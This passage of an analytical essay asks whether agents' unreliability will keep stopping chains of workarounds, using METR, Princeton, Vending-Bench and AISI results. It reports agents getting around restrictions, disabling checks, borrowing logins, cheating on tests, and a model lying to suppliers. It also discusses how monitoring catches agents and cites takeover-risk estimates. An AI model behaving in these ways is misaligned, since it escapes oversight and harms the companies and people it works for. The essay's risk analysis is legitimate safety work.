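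|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each link | 6% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Five tries at each link | 99.6% | 96% | 70% |

The lower row is probably too pessimistic, because an agent that tries more often is also more likely to be noticed. If each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting somebody who stops the run, the agent with five tries completes the chain in 8% of runs and is caught in 58%. Across many runs, a completion then comes before the first catch only about 12% of the time. For warnings to work, the chance of a catch has to rise enough as the agent tries more often, and that depends on how closely people or monitoring software are watching.

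Li and colleagues found that many failed runs in their business tasks ended cleanly, with no sign of failure. The agent had made valid changes to the records, and the tools had accepted them, but the changes were wrong or insufficient. The researchers detected these failures by checking the final state of the database, which few companies do after every run.

A catch also helps only if somebody acts on it. If only one catch in ten leads to a fix, a 1% chance of a catch gives only a 0.1% chance of a fix, and the figure for the agent without retries rises from 0.7% to 6%. At OpenAI, for example, the early sighting of the agents' message board hadn't reached the people who handled the security response. Redwood Research raises a similar problem with tests meant to show when burdensome safety measures are necessary, since the results must be clear enough to convince decision makers. It expects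 this to become easier before the risks are huge, because AI systems will be obviously powerful by then.

Fixes also take time. If agents start another 100,000 chains while people investigate, they will complete about seven on average, even without retries.

Who gets the warning also matters. Suppose 1,000 companies each start 1,000 chains, and each company stops its own chains after its first catch but tells nobody. Together they would still have six or seven completions, a tenth of the 66 they would have had if they had ignored every warning. If the first catch anywhere led to a fix everywhere, the chance of even one completion would be 0.7%. Premise 4 is therefore much safer if companies report their near misses and developers respond quickly, but that protection comes from people, not from the agents' incoherence.

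### Copies that fail or succeed together

Agents at different companies are often copies of the same model and behave in similar ways. If a copy at one company stops and asks whenever it reaches a closed folder, the copies elsewhere probably do too. The runs are then not independent, so the formula for the probability of at least one completion no longer holds. The average number of completions is still $Np$, but the distribution around that average changes.

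The next table covers 10,000 runs that start the office chain, with an average of 0.66 completions in every row. In the second row, one model release in a hundred has a habit that makes completion a hundred times as likely as the overall average, and the other releases never complete the chain. In the third row, the extreme case, the copies either all succeed or all fail.

| How the runs are related | Chance of at least one completion | Average number of completions if there are any |
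|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 1.4 |
| One release in a hundred carries all the risk | 1% | 66 |
| All succeed or all fail | 0.007% | 10,000 |

Shared habits partly support the brake argument, because they make it more likely that no chain is ever completed. But they also mean that a bad release causes many accidents at once. People have time to learn from the first few of 66 accidents if they are spread over a year, but if all 66 happen in the week after a release, they may be over before anyone has understood the first. A long record without completions would also be less reassuring, because it would cover only past releases.

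On the other hand, a shared habit is easier to correct. When one of OpenAI's long-running models got around restrictions, the company paused it and trained it further, which changed every later copy. No one could do the same for 10,000 employees who had each picked up a bad habit separately.

Agents can also have similar instructions. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used skills, which are instructions for complex work that users can share with each other. If somebody writes a skill that includes a way around a slow approval step, every agent that loads it starts with the same workaround. But a skill that tells the agent to ask for approval makes all the runs that use it safer.

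Runs at the same company can affect each other more directly, through what earlier runs leave behind. Suppose one office agent stops after the third row, leaving a working login, the extra computing quota and a disabled check. If the next agent can use them, it has only five links left, and its chance of finishing is about 0.24%, 37 times that of an agent starting from the beginning.

If every run could begin where the previous one had stopped, the chain would take about 20 runs on average instead of 15,000, assuming the same 30% chance at each link and that each run ends at its first failure. No single agent would need to stay coherent for long. This also assumes that each new agent finds the access earlier runs gained and has some reason to continue, and that nobody removes that access between runs. If a company removed it after each broken run, the average would go back to 15,000 runs.

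## Whether reliability improves with capability

Premise 5 of the brake argument is that incoherence will keep breaking chains as models improve. The main reason to doubt it is commercial. An agent that loses track of a workaround chain will also lose track of paid work, so developers train their models to lose track less often, and buyers move to the agents that do so least. This selection can produce agents that are able to complete longer workaround chains even if nobody wants them to.

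People want AI to be reliable, and for some tasks they need agents that do much better than usually succeed. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). METR pointed out in January 2026 that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

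The pressure to improve reliability is strongest for agents that work unattended, whose workarounds people are also least likely to see. It is weaker where people check the work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programming assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. A company that checks everything anyway has less reason to pay for the last few percent of reliability.

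Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that developers work on reducing an agent's total error, and the strength of the brake depends more on that total than on the share of it that is random. Suppose an agent fails at 30% of links and half of those failures are random, while its successor fails at 10% of links and 90% of those failures are random. The successor's errors are less consistent, but if failures at different links are independent, it completes all eight rows of the office agent's table in 43% of runs, compared with 6% for the older agent.

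### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence that agents are getting better at long tasks comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. These hours measure how long the tasks take a skilled person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

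METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split up. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The office agent's afternoon is rather like debugging in this way, so the time horizon is a better guide to within-run coherence than most test scores are.

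The office chain would take a knowledgeable person perhaps an hour, which is far shorter than a 27-hour horizon. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with that horizon would complete the chain in about 97% of runs. This assumes that the company's systems are like METR's tasks and that the agent is willing to take every workaround. For a chain that short, almost nothing would stop the agent except its own unwillingness to take a workaround.

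Most runs still can't complete longer chains, but that may soon change. The next table is for a chain that would take a skilled person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The last column uses the kind of curve that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, with a shape parameter of 0.6.

| Months from now | 50% horizon | Chance of completing the chain, constant hazard | Chance with a shape of 0.6 |
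|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 0.1% | 6% |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 3% | 16% |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 18% | 30% |
| 10.8 | 216 hours | 42% | 45% |

If the chance of derailing stays constant throughout a run, the share of chains that agents complete rises about 180-fold in just over seven months. The number of runs is growing much more slowly, judging by agents' pull requests on GitHub, which rose sixfold in half a year. If the trend holds, a company that relies on incoherence to stop dangerous chains faces a greater risk from improvements in agents than from growth in the number of runs.

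### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift every row of the table by only about four months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

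The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the 228 tasks in that set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks were meant to help with this, as many of them take people far longer.

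METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many very short tasks and the result would be very sensitive to any broken ones. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but it concerns tasks much shorter than a model's 50% horizon, not the rare successes on much longer ones.

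A more serious doubt is that the gains may not carry over to ordinary work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) covers the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. It reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which would explain the weaker results on these tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

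*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest version of this criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. By Naam's calculation, projecting METR's trend to September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. However, the 26.7 hours is his own extrapolation from another index, so the gap is partly a difference between two estimates. Real work can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its length, such as an impossible request.

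Even Naam's figures don't help the brake argument much if the office chain takes a person an hour. With an 80% chance of success on each 12 minutes of work, the agent completes the whole chain in $0.8^5$ of its runs, or about a third.

Workarounds are closer to checkable tasks than to tasks of judgement, so weak judgement may do little to stop a dangerous chain of actions. It may even make such a chain more likely, because an agent needs judgement to see that a manager would rather get a report a day late than have the agent use a colleague's account.

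Cheating also makes the horizon harder to interpret. METR's staff look for runs that reached the answer by cheating and re-score them where necessary. In June, METR could not produce a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert connects with cheating. If a run that cheats counts as a failure, the horizon understates how often an agent gets to the end by any available route, which is the relevant measure for a workaround chain.

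### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and measured agents' reliability separately from their success rate. Their twelve metrics cover four qualities: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can predict its own failures) and safety.

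They gave each of 15 models 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' replies, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

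Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's results page, still reports the same findings. These results might seem to support premise 5.

The two sets of results cover partly different models. The Princeton study's models range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It includes none from the second half of 2026, while METR's update dates from November. But this explains little of the difference between the results, since horizons were already growing fast during the 24 months that the Princeton study covers.

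The definitions explain more. For a task that the agent passes in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, the study's measure of outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2,$$

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. An agent that passes every task 10% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that passes every task 90% of the time. By this measure the second agent is no more consistent than the first. But if each link of the office chain is like one of these tasks, the first agent completes the chain once in 100 million runs and the second in 43% of them.

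So completed chains can become far more common as accuracy rises, even while consistency stays flat. Accuracy is therefore the more relevant measure for the brake argument. Consistency also can't stay low if accuracy keeps rising. An agent that passes 95% of all its runs must have a consistency score of at least 0.81, however its failures are spread over the tasks.

METR's results show why consistency may lag behind capability. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A better model succeeds reliably on many of the mixed tasks, but it gets mixed results on some that earlier models always failed. A test with enough hard tasks will therefore still show plenty of inconsistency, even though the model's horizon has grown.

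The individual metrics have different implications for chains. Agents coped well when tools failed, with most models scoring near the top of the scale. The simulated faults included failed authentication, much like the first problem the office agent meets. Retrying after such a fault shows the same persistence as working around it, though a retry is not itself a workaround. Rewording an instruction still disrupted many models' performance, but this hardly matters to a chain, because nobody rewords the manager's request partway through.

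The results on predictability give more support to the idea that unreliability will keep interrupting dangerous chains of actions. Models have become better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. They have made less progress at telling which of their own attempts failed, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it. An agent that can't recognize a failed attempt won't retry it. However, the researchers asked for confidence only at the end of a task, and an agent that tries to open a locked folder gets an error message, so it doesn't have to recognize that failure unaided.

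Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Graham and colleagues had found that larger models were more consistent on multiple-choice questions, which allow only a few answers. If Rabanser and colleagues are right, this kind of inconsistency is a poor brake on dangerous chains of actions, because an agent that knows more ways to reach a result has more left to try when one is blocked.

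The newest models also broke the airline's rules much less often, though they still made mistakes with charges and refunds. This might keep dangerous chains rare as models improve, but because of restraint rather than incoherence. According to the results page, the progress on rules and calibration is evidence that deliberate optimization works, and developers may not have aimed at consistency yet. If so, the slow progress on consistency, which seems to support premise 5, could speed up once customers demand it.

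These results come from two tests, each run with one software set-up. An AI judge assessed the safety of the runs. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where they could, and this may make agents look more reliable than they are in everyday use.

### Simulated businesses that last a year

Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, shows what has changed since the meltdowns of early 2025. Epoch AI describes the test as measuring whether an agent can stay coherent and profitable over a very long time. Each run now covers a simulated year and, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with at most 2,000 in the original. Suppliers are now sometimes dishonest, and deliveries can be late or fail.

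The latest detailed scores come from a version in which three agents competed on the same street and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The figure isn't comparable with scores from 2025, because the rules, length and competition were different. Still, an agent kept a business going for a simulated year, through thousands of messages, in a test designed to cause mistakes.

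Claude Opus 5, the most successful agent, was also the least honest. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how it broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The broken agreements are an odd kind of misconduct because they were agreements to fix prices, and customers gain when a cartel collapses. The lies to suppliers are a clearer case. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 heavily emphasized profit, which encouraged this behavior.

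Models that behave dishonestly don't always perform well. Claude Fable 5 did poorly on Vending-Bench but formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. There are too few models to tell whether better management leads to worse conduct. But the competition does show that misconduct need not interrupt a long run. An agent that cheats a cartel for months has to remember what it promised, to whom, and what it is actually charging.

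### Simulated attacks with many steps

Britain's AISI also tests something closer to a workaround chain. An agent must complete a fixed series of dependent steps in each of two simulated networks, 32 in a company's network and 7 in an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing effort allowed added a similar amount of progress, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

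Later models have finished both series. In AISI's spring 2026 tests, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one series in 6 of 10 attempts and all 7 steps of the other in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step series in 3 of 10 attempts. The new version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested before, so the improvement came without a new model release.

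A 60% success rate over 32 steps means that the agent gets past each step about 98.4% of the time, counting any retries. At that rate, it would complete an eight-step chain in about 88% of runs. A 30% success rate on the 7-step series works out to only 84% per step, so the shorter series was much harder per step. A chain's length is therefore a poor guide to how likely an agent is to complete it.

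AISI told these agents to attack, so the tests measure only whether they could. The results are good evidence against the idea that current agents must become incoherent somewhere in a chain of 32 dependent steps. The tests don't measure how often an office agent would start such a chain without being told to.

### Reliability without a better model

Users can also make an agent more reliable by changing the software around it. The simplest way is to let it retry failed steps. With retries, even an agent that fails most individual attempts can complete many chains of actions.

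Notes reduce how much the agent has to remember. In Vending-Bench 2, the software trims the agent's context at 69,000 tokens, while a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The agent writes roughly a thousand times as much as it can see at once, and it can stay on course for a year only because the essentials are in its notes and reminders. With a note such as "report must be online by this evening", the office agent would likewise still know the deadline after a summary dropped the manager's message.

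A second model can check each step. Suppose the agent makes an error at 2% of its steps and the chain takes 160 steps. Without a check, the agent completes the chain in about 4% of runs. If the second model catches 80% of the errors and the agent repairs them, only 0.4% of steps go wrong and the agent completes the chain in 53% of runs. If the second model is a copy of the agent that tends to miss the same errors, and it catches only 30% of them, the completion rate is about 10%.

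Teams help for a similar reason. If three agents vote on each of eight decisions and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The team gets all eight right in 80% of runs, compared with 43% for a single agent. A team can also replace members that derail, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so voting usually helps less than in this example.

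It is hard to measure how much each of these aids helps in practice. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI run a real shop, which lost money at first because mistakes and exploitable discounts piled up, but later did better. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles all arrived together, so nobody can tell which change helped.

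These aids can also strengthen the agent's restraint if the user sets them up to do so. The notes could include the manager's prohibitions, and the second model could flag the borrowed login. But a second model that checks only whether the page is online will approve the work even if the agent has just switched off the company's backups.

For premise 5, this means the brake can weaken after a model's release. A developer may test a model with simple software and find that it rarely gets beyond the third row. Six months later, a customer may run the same model with better notes, a checker and ten times the computing budget.

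### A low risk that rests on limited ability

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' or users' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from.

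Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as one of its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

"Capabilities" here means more than coherence, since a model could be very good at long tasks and still too clumsy to hide what it was doing. Anthropic and METR were also concerned with misaligned models, including ones with harmful aims of their own, which the brake argument leaves out. In both cases, though, people are safe partly because the models aren't yet capable enough, and developers are working to make them more capable.

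Redwood Research has guessed how much risk deliberately misaligned AIs might pose at two stages of development if companies took no special precautions. For AIs that triple the speed of AI research, it guesses that the danger is equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. For AIs just capable enough to fully automate that research, its guess is 25%. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they don't cover accidents, but a hundredfold rise between the two stages would leave little time to replace one kind of protection with another.

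METR followed up with a review of a different part of Anthropic's report, this time with much more access to the company's data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covers, which is about how long METR estimates time horizons take to double.
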